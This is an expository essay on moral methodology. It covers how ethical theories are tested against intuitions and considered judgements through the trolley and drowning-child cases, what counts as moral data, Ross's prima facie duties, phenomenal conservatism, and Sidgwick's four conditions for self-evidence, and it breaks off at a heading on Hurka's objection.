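# What counts as data in moral philosophy, and when an ethical theory should be rejected

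## How an ethical theory is tested against moral judgements

McPherson, in *Unifying Moral Methodology*, describes the core project of normative ethics as explaining systematically what people ought to do and why. An ethical theory attempts this explanation with a set of general principles from which, given the facts of a situation, a person can work out which acts are right. Philosophers have proposed many conflicting theories. Since no instrument measures rightness, they usually check a theory by comparing its implications with moral judgements that people already make. Kagan (2001), in *Thinking about Cases*, remarks that moral arguments noticeably depend a great deal on reactions to particular cases, real or imaginary.

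Critics of this practice have good reasons. Moral judgements conflict with one another, and some that were once widespread, such as the judgement that slavery is permissible, were badly wrong. Peter Singer suggested in 1974 that it might be best to "forget all about our particular moral judgments". Most moral philosophers have not followed that advice, but they have not agreed on an alternative. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a collection on the methods of moral philosophy, Suikkanen identifies two common attitudes. Some philosophers think John Rawls described the right method, reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts both judgements and principles until they agree. Others think moral philosophy has no method, and anything goes if the results are interesting enough.

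### Two theories and a runaway trolley

Utilitarianism is the theory that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being. Each person's well-being counts equally, and nothing else counts in itself, so killing or breaking a promise is wrong only when some alternative would have left people better off overall.

Duty-based ethics, or deontology, is the main rival. Its defenders hold that there is a reason against some acts, such as harming an innocent person, that does not depend on total well-being, and that such acts can be wrong even when they would do more good than harm. Some deontologists treat the duty not to do such acts as absolute, while others, including W. D. Ross, think one duty can outweigh another.

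A pair of imaginary cases separates the two theories. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the bystander is standing on a bridge over the track beside a large man. If the bystander pushes the man off, the trolley will kill him and stop, and the five will live. Bedke reports in *Intuitionism in Ethics* that people tend to approve of turning the trolley and disapprove of pushing the man, even though one person dies and five survive in each case.

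Utilitarianism fits the first verdict and conflicts with the second. Duty-based ethics can more easily explain the footbridge verdict, but its simpler versions have trouble with the switch case, because a flat rule against killing innocent people would also forbid turning the trolley. A deontologist who wants to keep both verdicts has to find a morally relevant difference between the cases. Two obvious candidates are that the bystander on the bridge uses physical force on the victim and that the victim's body stops the trolley. Philosophers use further cases to test such candidates separately. In one that Bedke describes, the man stands on a trap door that the bystander can open with a lever, so there is no push, but his body still stops the trolley. If dropping him seems just as wrong as pushing him, the push probably did not make the difference.

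The political scientist Keith Dowding distinguishes this comparative use of imaginary cases, which helps us find out what a judgement depends on, from their use in testing a general theory against a judgement. A case can also illustrate a claim or serve as a simplified analogy for a messier problem.

### The logic of the test

Applied to utilitarianism, the footbridge test has the form of a short argument:

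1. The right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being.
2. Of the acts open to the bystander, pushing the man produces the greatest total well-being.
3. So the right act is to push the man.

The first line is the theory, the second describes the case, and the third is the verdict, which follows from the first two. Most people find the verdict false, and if it is, at least one of the first two lines must be false too. A person can therefore give up the theory, give up the description of the case, or accept the verdict and give up the judgement that pushing is wrong. Keeping the theory, the description and the judgement would be inconsistent, but logic alone doesn't determine which one to give up.

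Utilitarians have often disputed the description. Nobody on a real bridge could be sure that a man's body would stop a trolley, and people would live in fear if strangers were in the habit of sacrificing them. Philosophers block this reply by stipulating in an imaginary case that the push will work and that nobody will hear of it, so that the clash is between the theory and the judgement alone. But someone who has been told that the push is certain to work may still be reacting to the sort of push that happens in the world, which might well fail and leave six people dead. That person's judgement is then partly about a different case, and is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems.

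When an ethical theory conflicts with a moral judgement, philosophers seldom go back to ask how well supported the theory was. *Moral Intuition* (McMahan 2013) gives the example of R. M. Hare, whose version of the Golden Rule holds that people should do to others what they are glad that others did to them. Hare found that the rule counts against most abortions, since the person who would have existed would be glad to have been born, and that it also counts against remaining childless. Readers who balk at this consider the argument apart from the theory and ask whether the gladness of a possible future person bears on abortion, rather than returning to Hare's earlier books to check the theory's foundations.

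McMahan thinks this is reasonable. People let physics overrule their common-sense beliefs about matter because physical theories have made successful predictions and given us control over nature. No moral theory has a comparable record, and philosophers have not even agreed on what would justify one. So a moral theory should not overrule an intuition merely because it is a theory. But McMahan adds that doubts about theories do not justify confidence in intuitions, which need some support of their own.

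A theory can also fail even if all its verdicts are right. Baumann (2025), in *Scientific Underdetermination and the Analogy to Ethics*, says that a moral theory should both give the correct verdicts about cases and explain them. In a country with excellent laws, the theory that an act is wrong whenever the law forbids it correctly implies that murder is wrong. But murder would still be wrong if parliament repealed the law against it, so the theory gives the wrong explanation for a correct verdict.

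### Judgements, intuitions and principles

A moral judgement is a belief that some act, person, institution or principle is right or wrong, good or bad, whether or not the belief rests on argument. Philosophers give special weight to considered judgements, which a person makes when informed, calm and disinterested, and holds with confidence. Someone who angrily judges their own tax bill unfair is making a moral judgement, but not a considered one, because they are neither calm nor disinterested.

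Philosophers use the word "intuition" in different senses. McMahan uses it for a judgement that a person does not infer from other beliefs. Bedke sets out a view, now common among philosophers who study intuitions, on which a person has an intuition when a claim seems true to them, whether or not they believe it. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, one line looks longer than the other even to people who have measured both and know they are equal. Similarly, many utilitarians probably still have the intuition that it is wrong to kill a healthy person and use the organs to save five patients. They do not believe it, because they have accepted a theory on which the killing would be right. Distinguishing intuitions from beliefs makes it possible to describe such people. It also matters for experiments, since a survey that asks for a verdict may record what respondents believe rather than what seems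 true to them.

A moral response is an intuition if it is not reached by inference. The thought that killing people is wrong is an intuition if someone finds it compelling in itself, but not if they derive it from the premise that God forbids killing. Intuitions need not be quick. McMahan compares a complicated moral case to a complicated painting, which a viewer may have to study at length before forming a view of it. Calling a response an intuition also does not imply that it comes from a special moral sense or is free from error. Some older intuitionists made claims of that sort, and McMahan thinks these claims did much to discredit the appeal to intuitions.

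The fact that someone has an intuition is also different from the claim that seems true to them. Suppose a survey shows that most people have the intuition that pushing the man is wrong. Utilitarianism is consistent with that result, because it is a theory about which acts are right and implies nothing about how people will react to an imagined case. The claim that pushing the man *is* wrong does contradict the theory. To turn the survey into an objection, a critic needs a further premise, that a claim's seeming true to people is some reason to think it true. Alternatively, the critic can argue directly from the claim without appealing to people's intuitions, in which case a utilitarian will ask what supports it.

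Principles can seem true or false, just as verdicts about cases can. A principle is a general claim about what makes acts right or wrong, or about which features of a situation matter. In *Normative Ethics* (1998), Kagan holds that a theory has to fit opinions about cases and principles, about the nature of morality, and even about what counts as an adequate explanation.

### Four claims about two children

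Judgements about cases and judgements about principles can collide without any theory in the picture. Singer made the best-known example famous in 1972, in an argument about famine relief. A child is drowning in a pond, and a passer-by can save the child at the cost of $5 to clean a pair of shoes. Far away another child will die unless someone gives $5 to a charity. Consider four claims:

- (A) It is wrong to let the child in the pond drown in order to save $5.
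- (B) It is permissible to decline to give the $5 that would save the distant child.
- (C) Distance does not matter in itself.
- (D) No other difference between the two cases matters.

Many people find each of these plausible, at least at first, yet they cannot all be true. If (C) and (D) are true, the cases do not differ in any way that matters. Two choices that are alike in every way that matters must have the same moral status, so either both refusals are wrong or both are permissible. But if (A) and (B) are true, the first refusal is wrong and the second is permissible.

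Any three of the claims are consistent, and together they form an argument against the fourth. Someone who accepts (A), (C) and (D) must conclude that refusing to donate is wrong, which is roughly Singer's conclusion. Someone who accepts (A), (B) and (C) must hold that some difference other than distance matters, perhaps that only one person can reach the pond while millions could give to the charity. Someone who accepts (A), (B) and (D) must hold that distance itself matters. The remaining option is to reject (A), which few people do.

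Claim (C) allows distance to matter indirectly, for instance by making it less certain that help will arrive. The example removes that uncertainty by stipulating that the $5 would save the child. Whether any real charity can save a life for $5 is a separate, factual question. Claim (D) is unlike the others because hardly anyone finds it immediately obvious that no other difference matters. People who accept it do so after considering other differences and finding none that matters, and they may have missed one.

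The same problem arises in many cases besides the pond. In *On the Appeal to Intuitions in Ethics*, Singer discusses the philosopher Peter Unger, who collected people's responses to a wide variety of examples about saving lives and found the responses very hard to reconcile.

### What might count as data

Philosophers often use "data" to mean the judgements against which a theory is tested, by analogy with observations in science, but they disagree about what counts as data. McGinn, in *Data in Philosophy*, describes half a dozen rival views of what philosophical data are, including intuitions about concepts, the results of the sciences and surveys of people's opinions. In ethics, the definition affects how much a theory has to explain and whether the data can contradict one another.

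The simplest proposal is that the data are whatever moral beliefs people hold. A researcher could then collect them by questionnaire, and all four pond claims would count as data wherever enough people accepted them. In a society that took slavery for granted, the claim that slavery is permissible would also count. It would then be evidence against any theory that condemned slavery, which is hard to accept if data are supposed to be a guide to the truth.

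Another proposal takes the data to be intuitions, or what *seems* true, rather than beliefs. Bedke describes a supporting principle, phenomenal conservatism, which holds that if someone believes a claim because it seems true, the belief has some justification, though further evidence can defeat it. On this view, a utilitarian who still finds the organ case repugnant has a datum to deal with, whatever they have come to believe. Intuitions vary from person to person and, like perceptual appearances, can mislead.

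Self-evidence is a far stricter standard. A claim is self-evident if it is true and understanding it properly is enough to justify believing it. Being obvious is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. Bedke borrows an example from the philosopher Sarah McGrath. It is obviously wrong to encourage children to smoke, but someone who didn't know what smoking does to the body could understand that claim perfectly without being justified in believing it. Many everyday moral judgements depend on facts in this way, so they would not count as data under this standard. Self-evident claims also cannot conflict, because they are true by definition, so at most three of the four pond claims could be self-evident, even if all four feel compelling.

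In *Is There A Sound Philosophical Method?*, a summary of their 2022 book *Philosophical Methodology*, Bengson, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau define a datum as a pretheoretical consideration that inquirers, taken collectively, have good reason to believe. Data are the "common currency" of an inquiry, meaning that all theorists should attend to them, even if some dispute them. People can have good reason to believe a false claim, so all four pond claims might be data on this definition, although at least one must be rejected. The definition is part of a three-level method for building theories, which they apply to the nature of morality in *The Moral Universe*.

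A workable requirement for a "pretheoretical" judgement is that nobody has derived it from the theory under test. If a utilitarian deduces from utilitarianism that pushing the man is right, that judgement is not evidence for utilitarianism. "Pretheoretical" cannot mean untouched by theory, because, as McMahan points out, commitment to a moral theory can gradually reshape a person's intuitions, much as a religious upbringing can.

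According to Bengson and colleagues, theorists may reject data but must defend doing so. Utilitarians may deny that pushing the man is wrong, for example, but they need an argument, perhaps that the judgement is a response to physical contact and that physical contact does not matter. Pointing out that utilitarianism implies that the push is not wrong would only restate the conflict between the theory and the judgement.

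The definition does not settle which moral judgements people have good reason to believe, and philosophers disagree about that as much as ever. In 1974 Singer advised forgetting about particular moral judgements because he assumed that they probably derive from discarded religions, warped views about sex, and customs that once helped groups survive. Someone who shares that assumption could accept the definition and conclude that judgements about the pond and footbridge cases are not data.

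## Ross: the convictions of thoughtful people are the data

In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) took nearly the opposite view to Singer's. He held that moral philosophers should take as their data what "thoughtful and well-educated" people are convinced is right or wrong, much as natural scientists rely on what they perceive with their senses. A physicist can ignore what educated people think about falling bodies and watch some bodies fall. A moral philosopher has no such observations to use, because on Ross's view thinking is the only way to find out what is right. Someone who rejects the results of that thinking therefore has nothing left to test a theory against.

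Ross accepted that some moral convictions are false. People discover that some perceptions are illusions through further perceptions, as when they pull a bent-looking stick out of the water and see that it is straight. Similarly, a moral conviction should be rejected when it conflicts with other convictions that hold up better under reflection, not merely because it conflicts with a theory. Ross thought that some of what we call moral opinion is really knowledge. If a person knows that a promise matters in itself, then any theory that denies this is false, however simple it is.

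Utilitarians may answer that their own principle, that the only duty is to produce as much good as possible, is also self-evident. It is then one more moral conviction that has to survive reflection alongside the others. Ross reported that he had earnestly tried to stop believing that promises bind apart from their results, and had failed. He expected most readers to fail too.

### A promise worth 1,000 units of good

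Ross was arguing chiefly against G. E. Moore, who held that the right act is the one that produces the most good, and that pleasure is not the only good. Utilitarians who count only well-being as good share Moore's principle about rightness, so an argument that refutes the principle also refutes their view.

Suppose keeping a promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good for A, while breaking it would produce 1,001 units for B, to whom the promiser has promised nothing. All the other consequences are equally good. (Nobody can measure good this precisely. The figures only show which total is larger.) Moore's principle implies that keeping the promise would be wrong. Ross thought this was far from self-evident, and that only a much larger difference could justify breaking the promise. He also thought that if both benefits would go to A, one extra unit would not entitle the promiser to replace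 the promised service with a different one.

Utilitarians reply that the other consequences are never equal, because keeping a promise strengthens people's confidence in promises and breaking one weakens it. Suppose the effect on confidence adds 30 units if the promise is kept and loses 20 if it is broken. Then keeping it produces 1,030 units and breaking it 981, and the utilitarian can agree with common sense. Ross answered that if the gain in confidence is x and the loss is y, we can always imagine a benefit to B of 1,000 + x + y + z, where z is as small as we like. If z = 1, B's benefit is 1,051. Subtracting the 20 lost leaves 1,031 units, one more than keeping the promise produces, so the utilitarian must again recommend breaking it. Ross also imagined two men dying alone together, one of whom has made the other a promise. The promise still seems binding, even though keeping or breaking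 it would not affect anyone else's confidence.

Ross used the example to challenge the claim that it is obvious that an act is right exactly when it produces the most good. He saw no way to deduce this connection from anything else, and he thought no one could establish it by observation, since that would mean tracing the consequences of a great many acts into an unending future. He still thought consequences mattered. He held that a person should break a trivial promise to help the victims of an accident, and that where there is no special obligation, the right act is the one that does the most good.

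Utilitarians can still reply to Ross's example in two ways. One is to accept that the promise should be broken and say that ordinary thinking about promises is mistaken. The other, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) calls compelling, is to treat promise-keeping as good in itself, or promise-breaking as bad in itself. If breaking a promise is itself worth minus 200 units, a gain of one unit elsewhere cannot make up for it. Ross could raise B's benefit again until breaking the promise produces one more unit of good than keeping it. But the total would then already include the importance of the promise, and it is much less clear that the promiser should still keep it. So the example is strong against theories on which promises matter only for their effects, but weaker against theories that count promise-keeping as good in itself.

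### Seven prima facie duties

Ross's own explanation of the example is that a promise creates a prima facie duty. This is a consideration that would settle what to do if nothing else of moral importance were involved, but that other considerations can outweigh. The Latin phrase suggests something that only appears to be so at first sight, and Ross apologised for it. A prima facie duty is a real feature of the situation and does not vanish when something outweighs it. Someone who rightly breaks a promise to help accident victims still owes the other person some amends. There are seven duties on Ross's list:

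- fidelity, or keeping promises, including the implicit promise not to lie that people make by entering a conversation
- reparation, or making up for wrongs one has done
- gratitude, or returning services
- justice, or preventing distributions of happiness that do not match what people merit
- beneficence, or improving the condition of others
- self-improvement in virtue or intelligence
- non-maleficence, or not injuring others

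Ross did not claim that the list was complete, and a few pages later he included justice and self-improvement in a general duty to produce good. He thought it more pressing not to injure people than to benefit them, and he thought promises normally come before beneficence, but he gave no general rules for weighing the duties. Critics complained that such a list is unsystematic. Ross replied that loyalty to the facts matters more than symmetry, and that his opponents had drawn up their lists of goods the same way, by reflecting on what they really thought.

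### Certain principles and uncertain verdicts

People learn these duties from instances, which Ross compared with learning arithmetic. A child sees that two matches and two matches make four, then that two balls and two balls do, and eventually that two and two must make four. Likewise, a person sees that there is something right about keeping one particular promise, then another, and with enough maturity grasps that this is true of keeping any promise. The general claim is then self-evident, although nobody is born knowing it.

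Verdicts about what to do, all things considered, never become self-evident. Whether an act of promise-keeping is right depends on everything about it, including whether it injures someone, whereas an isosceles triangle has two equal angles whatever else is true of it. Ross gave two reasons why such verdicts remain uncertain. Any act has effects that nobody can foresee, and some of them will count for or against it. Even someone who knew every relevant consideration would have no principle for adding them up, just as a critic cannot calculate how beautiful a poem is from its separate merits and faults.

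In the footbridge case, the duty not to injure the man conflicts with the duty to help the five, so for Ross it can only be a probable opinion that pushing him is wrong. But he thinks people can know that they have a duty not to injure others which is distinct from the duty to do good. Utilitarians deny that there is such a distinct duty, so Ross's case against them does not depend on the footbridge verdict. He also does not need to be certain what the promiser should do in the 1,000-unit case. If it is not self-evident that the promiser must break the promise, then Moore's principle is not self-evident either.

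### Phenomenal conservatism

Bedke reports that most recent intuitionists have avoided relying on self-evidence. Ross's principles of duty do not seem true by definition, and it is hard to explain how merely understanding them could justify someone in believing them. An influential alternative is phenomenal conservatism, which holds that people have some reason to believe what seems true to them. Michael Huemer, its best-known defender, applies it to perception and memory as well as to ethics. A driver who seems to remember locking the car has some reason to believe that it is locked, but loses that reason on seeing the door open or learning that they often imagine having locked it. Moral intuitions can likewise lose their force if other moral claims count against them, or if there is evidence that they are unreliable, for instance because they change with the wording or order of the cases.

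This claim is much weaker than Ross's claim to knowledge. It allows data to be false and to conflict, so all four claims about the two children could have some support at once. It also covers verdicts about particular cases. Its main attraction is that people seem to have no alternative, since anyone who tries to prove that their perception or memory is reliable has to rely on how other things seem. But phenomenal conservatism is very permissive. It gives some initial credit to whatever seems true to anyone, whereas Sidgwick would trust an apparently self-evident claim only if it passed four tests.

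### The slavery objection

Thoughtful, educated people accepted slavery for much of recorded history. Aristotle argued in the *Politics* that some human beings are slaves by nature. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* links Ross's respect for established moral opinion to Aristotle's. A philosopher using Ross's method in ancient Athens would apparently have had to count the belief that slavery is permissible as part of the data.

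Ross distinguished the main moral convictions, which he regarded as knowledge, from opinions about particular institutions, which rest on an imperfect study of the good and harm those institutions do. He could reply that approval of slavery is an opinion of the second sort. This is partly convincing, since defenders of slavery often relied on false claims about what enslaved people were like and what was good for them. But a slaveholder could also accept the duty not to injure others and believe that it hardly applied to enslaved people. A better study of the institution might not have corrected this mistake about whom a basic duty protects.

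A better reply is that people can correct the mistake with other moral convictions. Someone who believes it is wrong to injure the innocent, and who can find no difference between enslaved and free people that would justify treating them so differently, has a strong argument against slavery. Any argument against slavery needs some moral premise like this. So the history of slavery does not show that ethics could do without moral convictions.

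Slavery damages Ross's claim that the convictions of "the best people" deserve the greatest respect because many generations have reflected on them, since many generations reflected and still kept slaves. Ross can answer that those people were not really thoughtful only if he has some test of thoughtfulness other than agreement with him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out that Ross sometimes appeals to thoughtful people and sometimes to the "plain man", and that the more willing he is to revise the plain man's views, the less it matters that utilitarianism conflicts with them.

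Phenomenal conservatives have to say that if slavery seemed permissible to a slaveholder, the slaveholder had some justification for believing it was. They can add that the slaveholder's obvious self-interest and the protests of the enslaved were enough to defeat that justification. Many people will think the slaveholder never had any justification at all.

### Fish, pizza and the comparison with science

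If moral convictions are like observations, they should sometimes count against scientific claims, but Barber (2013) argues in *Science's Immunity to Moral Refutation* that they never seem to. Suppose people are convinced that eating fish is permissible, and marine biologists then find evidence that it causes fish great pain. If causing unnecessary pain is wrong, and people can live happily without eating fish, the conviction and the finding cannot both be true. The finding is a reason to reconsider the conviction, but it would be strange to cite the conviction alongside the neurological studies as evidence that fish feel no pain.

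Even very weak evidence should break ties between theories, but Barber thinks moral convictions do not. When two theories in physics fit the data equally well, neither becomes more likely because it fits better with our moral views.

Barber explains this with a trip to a pizzeria. Someone who wants pizza decides that it makes sense to go into town, then dimly remembers hearing that the pizzeria has closed. The trip made sense only if the pizzeria was open, so it would be absurd to argue that the memory must be wrong because the trip makes sense. Similarly, the view that eating fish is permissible rests on the assumption that it does not cause them much pain, so using that view to defend the assumption would be circular. Barber concludes that verdicts about particular situations get all their support from general principles together with the facts. If that is right, those verdicts are not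 independent evidence for or against the principles.

Barber thinks followers of Ross largely escape the objection because they can treat the general principles as the foundation. We learn from particular promises first, but the principle need not depend on them for its justification. The drawback is that this reply fits Ross's comparison of ethics with mathematics much better than his comparison of moral convictions with sense-perceptions.

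Philosophers who do want to use verdicts as evidence also have a good answer. Such a verdict supports the conditional claim that eating fish is permissible if it causes them little pain. No discovery about fish could contradict that claim, so the claim could never be evidence against such a discovery, but it can still be evidence for or against a moral principle. Barber rejects the related idea that only verdicts about imaginary cases have support of their own, arguing that people judge real and imaginary cases with the same mental equipment. That may well be true, but people can draw the conditional claim from either kind of case. The conditional claim also accounts for a point Barber emphasises, that biologists do not have to explain why eating fish ever seemed permissible. They only have to show that people were wrong about the pain.

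### Whether philosophers use intuitions as evidence

Herok (2023), in the *Synthese* article *Intuitions are never used as evidence in ethics*, calls it a dogma that moral philosophers rely on intuitions as evidence. Herok distinguishes having an intuition from its content, the claim that seems true. Herok accepts that philosophers often use intuitive claims as premises, but argues that they do not take a claim to be true *because* it seems true. Premises can share a feature that nobody treats as evidence for them, such as coming from carbon-based life forms.

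Judith Jarvis Thomson's work on the trolley problem is one of Herok's main examples. Thomson asked friends whether a bystander could turn the trolley if this meant using the victim's nail file without permission. They thought so, but Thomson was unsure. She looked for a reason, and decided that her friends were right because the property right involved was trivial. If intuitions were the evidence, she might instead have counted them or asked whose were more reliable. On this account, an intuition is more like a hunch that can lead a detective to fingerprints but that the detective would not present in court.

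This leaves Ross's method mostly intact, since he started from the premise that promises bind and did not infer it from the fact that they seem to. The thesis is also about how philosophers argue in print, so it does not refute phenomenal conservatism, a principle about what people are justified in believing. Thomson's reason raises the same question again, because it relies on a further moral claim about which rights are trivial. Herok agrees that every argument has some unsupported premises, and suggests that philosophers choose ones their readers already accept. But readers in a slave-owning society would have accepted some terrible premises. If readers did not accept that promises bind, Ross admitted that he could not prove it and could only ask them to reflect again.

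## Sidgwick: common-sense morality must pass four tests

Ross's appeal to thoughtful people needs an independent test of which convictions to trust. Henry Sidgwick had proposed such a test more than half a century earlier, in *The Methods of Ethics* (first edition 1874, seventh 1907). He set four conditions that a moral claim must meet to be as certain as possible, and concluded that the ordinary rules about promises, truth-telling and justice do not meet them.

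*Sidgwick's Ethics* (Skelton 2025) traces *The Methods of Ethics* to a practical problem. To hold his fellowship at Trinity College, Cambridge, Sidgwick had to subscribe to the Thirty-Nine Articles of the Church of England, and by 1869 he no longer believed all of them. Keeping the post seemed dishonest, but he also saw a benefit in having fellows who were intelligent enough to doubt. He did not think common-sense morality could settle the question. He eventually decided that the dishonesty would do more harm than his staying would do good, and he resigned.

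Sidgwick called any rational procedure for working out what a person ought to do a "method of ethics". He thought ordinary people use several at once without noticing, and he examined three. Rational egoism requires each person to seek their own greatest happiness, while utilitarianism requires them to seek everyone's. The third, which he called dogmatic intuitionism, is an attempt to turn common-sense morality into a system. Its defenders hold that people can see directly that certain kinds of act, such as keeping a promise, are right regardless of some of their consequences.

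Sidgwick rejected dogmatic intuitionism, but he agreed that moral knowledge depends on intuition. Nobody can infer what ought to happen from facts about what does happen, so every moral argument needs at least one moral premise that people know without inferring it. Utilitarians need one too, because experience might show that everyone seeks pleasure but could not show that anyone ought to seek it.

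Sidgwick examined common-sense morality in two stages. He first set out what people believe about benevolence, justice, promises and so on, without asking whether they are right. He then went back through the same rules and asked whether any is a self-evident truth. Some reviewers read this as an attack from outside, but Sidgwick replied that the morality he was examining was his own as much as anyone's.

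### The four conditions

Sidgwick held that a claim which seems self-evident has the highest certainty available if it meets these conditions:

1. Its terms are clear and precise.
2. Careful reflection confirms that it is self-evident.
3. It is consistent with the other claims that one accepts as self-evident.
4. Nobody who is as likely to be right as oneself denies it.

The second condition guards against mistaking a strong feeling, or an opinion heard many times, for an intuition. Sidgwick compared moral rules with etiquette. Most people see what is polite as quickly and clearly as they see what is right, but on reflection they admit that the rules of politeness rest only on custom. Some of their moral rules may have no better basis, and people notice this more easily in the morality of others than in their own.

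If reflection can establish that a claim is self-evident, the other conditions seem unnecessary. Hurka, in *Sidgwick on Consequentialism and Deontology*, suggests that reflection establishes only that the claim really does *seem* self-evident, and isn't just familiar or welcome. The claim may still be false, and conflict with other intuitions or disagreement with other people can reveal that.

The fourth condition assumes that truth is the same for everyone. If two people contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong, and someone who has no more reason to suspect the other person's judgement than their own should become neutral for the time being. Sidgwick expected such a person to waver, affirming the claim when they think about it and hesitating when they remember the dissenter. Skelton notes that in other writings Sidgwick asked only for some loss of confidence, which is a much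 weaker demand because a person can lose some confidence in a claim and still believe it.

This condition gives some reason to doubt a slaveholder's belief that slavery was permissible. Enslaved people could deny it, and he needed independent grounds for trusting their judgement less than his own. But many slaveholders thought they had such grounds, and the condition does not settle whether they did.

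### Promise-keeping on trial

Sidgwick thought that if any common-sense rule is an axiom, it should be the rule that people ought to keep their promises, which is simpler and more definite than the others. He first asked what makes a promise binding. A man who announces that he will give up alcohol for a year, and has a drink a week later, looks inconsistent. If he had pledged to give it up, people would call him untrustworthy. Sidgwick concluded that the duty is to meet expectations one has deliberately raised in others, not simply to make one's actions match one's words.

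Some qualifications to the duty to keep promises cause no trouble. A promise binds in the sense in which both sides understood it, the person who received it can cancel it, and it cannot override a definite earlier obligation. Most people would not think to list these qualifications, but accept them once someone explains them, just as people who could not define a circle will recognise a good definition.

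People disagree about other qualifications. Suppose someone promised to buy a house after the seller lied to them. If the promise was explicitly conditional on the seller's statement being true, it does not bind. Most people would say the same if both sides understood that the buyer would not have promised without the lie. Sidgwick found common sense doubtful when the lie was only one of the buyer's reasons, or when the seller merely hinted at something false or kept quiet about a defect, which the law of the time often allowed.

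Circumstances may also change before the promiser can act. People generally agree that the promisee should then release the promiser, but they disagree about what the promiser should do if the promisee refuses. If the promisee has died, nobody can grant a release. Many would say that the promiser should do what the dead person would have wanted, but it is hard to infer this from wishes they formed in a very different situation. Some would therefore stick to the letter of the promise, while others think it no longer binds at all.

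Promises that would harm the promisee raise another problem. Nobody should hand over poison because they promised to, even if the promisee is convinced that it is wholesome food. But if the promiser merely thinks the promised thing will probably do some harm, and the promisee disagrees, the promiser ought to defer at some point, and Sidgwick could find no clear answer about where that point is. A similar problem arises when keeping a promise would burden the promiser. People think a foolish promise still binds, but many conscientious people would break one that required an enormous sacrifice for a small benefit.

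Almost everyone accepts "keep your promises", but the rule is too vague to meet the first condition. A version precise enough to decide these cases would not meet the fourth, because conscientious people would dispute it, and it would need so many qualifications that it would hardly seem self-evident. Sidgwick added that people are confident about the simple rule only because they have not thought about the exceptions. When they do, they often weigh harms and benefits, as a utilitarian would. He reached similar verdicts on the other main rules, including the rule against lying. People allow lies to invalids, children and robbers, but they do not agree on a principle that covers these exceptions.

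This is a strong argument against treating the rule as an axiom, but a weaker one against using judgements about promises as data. Sidgwick listed conditions under which there is a clear consensus that a promise binds. They include that it was not obtained by force or fraud, that circumstances have not materially changed, and that keeping it would not harm the promisee or require a disproportionate sacrifice from the promiser. Ross's promise worth 1,000 units of good can meet all of these conditions, so disagreement about promises to the dead is no reason to doubt that such a promise binds.

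Sidgwick could appeal to introspection. Skelton quotes him as reporting that the claim "I ought to keep my promises", however true, seemed on reflection to need some justification. Ross reflected on the same claim and found that it needed none. If they were equally competent, the fourth condition requires each of them to be less sure of his view.

### The axioms and the argument for utilitarianism

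Sidgwick thought that a few more abstract principles do meet the conditions. Skelton sets out several, which come under three headings:

- **Justice.** If it would be wrong for B to treat A in a certain way, it cannot be right for A to treat B in that way merely because they are different people. There has to be some difference in their natures or circumstances that is a reasonable ground for treating them differently.
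- **Prudence.** A person ought to aim at their own good on the whole, and should not care less about a future good merely because it is in the future.
- **Benevolence.** A person ought to regard anyone else's good as much as their own, unless it is smaller, or they are less certain of recognising or achieving it.

Many interpreters think the axiom of prudence covers only the point about time, but Skelton argues that it also includes the duty to seek one's own good. Sidgwick inferred the axiom of benevolence from two others. One is that, from "the point of view of the Universe", no individual's good is more important than the equal good of anyone else. The other is that a rational being ought to aim at good generally, not merely at part of it.

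The axiom of justice is hard to deny but does not settle much, because it leaves open which differences are relevant.

The argument for utilitarianism starts from benevolence:

1. Everyone ought to promote the good of all, giving equal weight to equal amounts.
2. Happiness is the only thing that is good in itself.
3. So everyone ought to promote the happiness of all, giving equal weight to equal amounts.
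4. No independent moral principle competes with this one.
5. So the right act is the one that produces the greatest total happiness.

Sidgwick admitted that the axiom of benevolence is one moral principle and does not show that it is the only one. That is why he needed the fourth step, and why the examination of common sense matters so much to his case. If promise-keeping were an independent duty, the fourth step would be false. Skelton adds that Sidgwick seems simply to have assumed that promoting the good means producing as much of it as possible.

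The second step has trouble meeting Sidgwick's own fourth condition. Kant, Moore, Ross and Broad all denied that every pleasure is good in itself. Hastings Rashdall gave the example of a bullfight with so many spectators that their enjoyment outweighs the animals' pain. He thought a humane person would still condemn it, because pleasure in cruelty is bad. Sidgwick's reply to people who value knowledge or virtue for their own sake was that pursuing them in that way tends to make people happy. That reply does not help with the bullfight, where the objection is to the spectators' pleasure itself.

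### What common sense is still for

Sidgwick denied that common-sense rules are axioms, but he then showed at length how well utilitarianism fits them. For example, telling the truth is usually useful, and people hesitate to insist on it when it isn't, such as when a criminal would exploit it or bad news would endanger a patient. He also wrote that people are likely to declare a philosopher's method invalid if its conclusions conflict flagrantly with common opinion.

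Rawls read Sidgwick as using reflective equilibrium to argue that utilitarianism fits considered judgements better than its rivals do. Singer replied in 1974 that Sidgwick's case rests on self-evident axioms. They therefore disagree about whether Sidgwick's data were ordinary moral judgements or a handful of abstract principles. If Singer is right, Sidgwick must have compared utilitarianism with common sense for some purpose other than testing it against data.

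Skelton (2010), in *Henry Sidgwick's Moral Epistemology*, agrees with Singer about the axioms but argues that agreement with common sense gives them no extra support, whereas Singer sometimes allowed that it gives them a little. On Skelton's reading, Sidgwick points out this agreement to persuade people who already accept common-sense morality. Suppose Zelda believes that we should avoid causing pain to rational beings. Amy asks why rationality matters, since pain is bad for whoever feels it, and Zelda comes to believe that we should avoid causing pain to any being. She started from the narrower principle, but now sees that it follows from the wider one, which does not depend on it. Skelton thinks Sidgwick hoped to lead his readers from common-sense rules to utilitarianism in the same way.

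There is good evidence for this reading. Sidgwick thought that even a coherent code of common-sense rules would seem "an accidental aggregate of precepts" until someone found a rational basis for it. Early editions of the *Methods* also described utilitarianism as giving the rules "a further justification", which suggests they already had one, and he dropped the phrase from the fourth edition. His remark about flagrant conflict is harder to explain. Skelton answers that nobody can say exactly when a conflict becomes flagrant, so the remark cannot decide between theories. But a vague limit can still rule out extreme theories, and Sidgwick does seem to have accepted such a limit.

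Skelton's 2010 article treats the four conditions purely as ways of excluding error. In the 2025 book, Skelton is more willing to give coherence a role, and finds merit in the view that an axiom becomes more certain when it fits with other axioms and when other competent philosophers accept it. This support still doesn't come from common sense, because Sidgwick had in mind philosophers like Kant and Samuel Clarke.

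### Hurka's objection: "other things equal"

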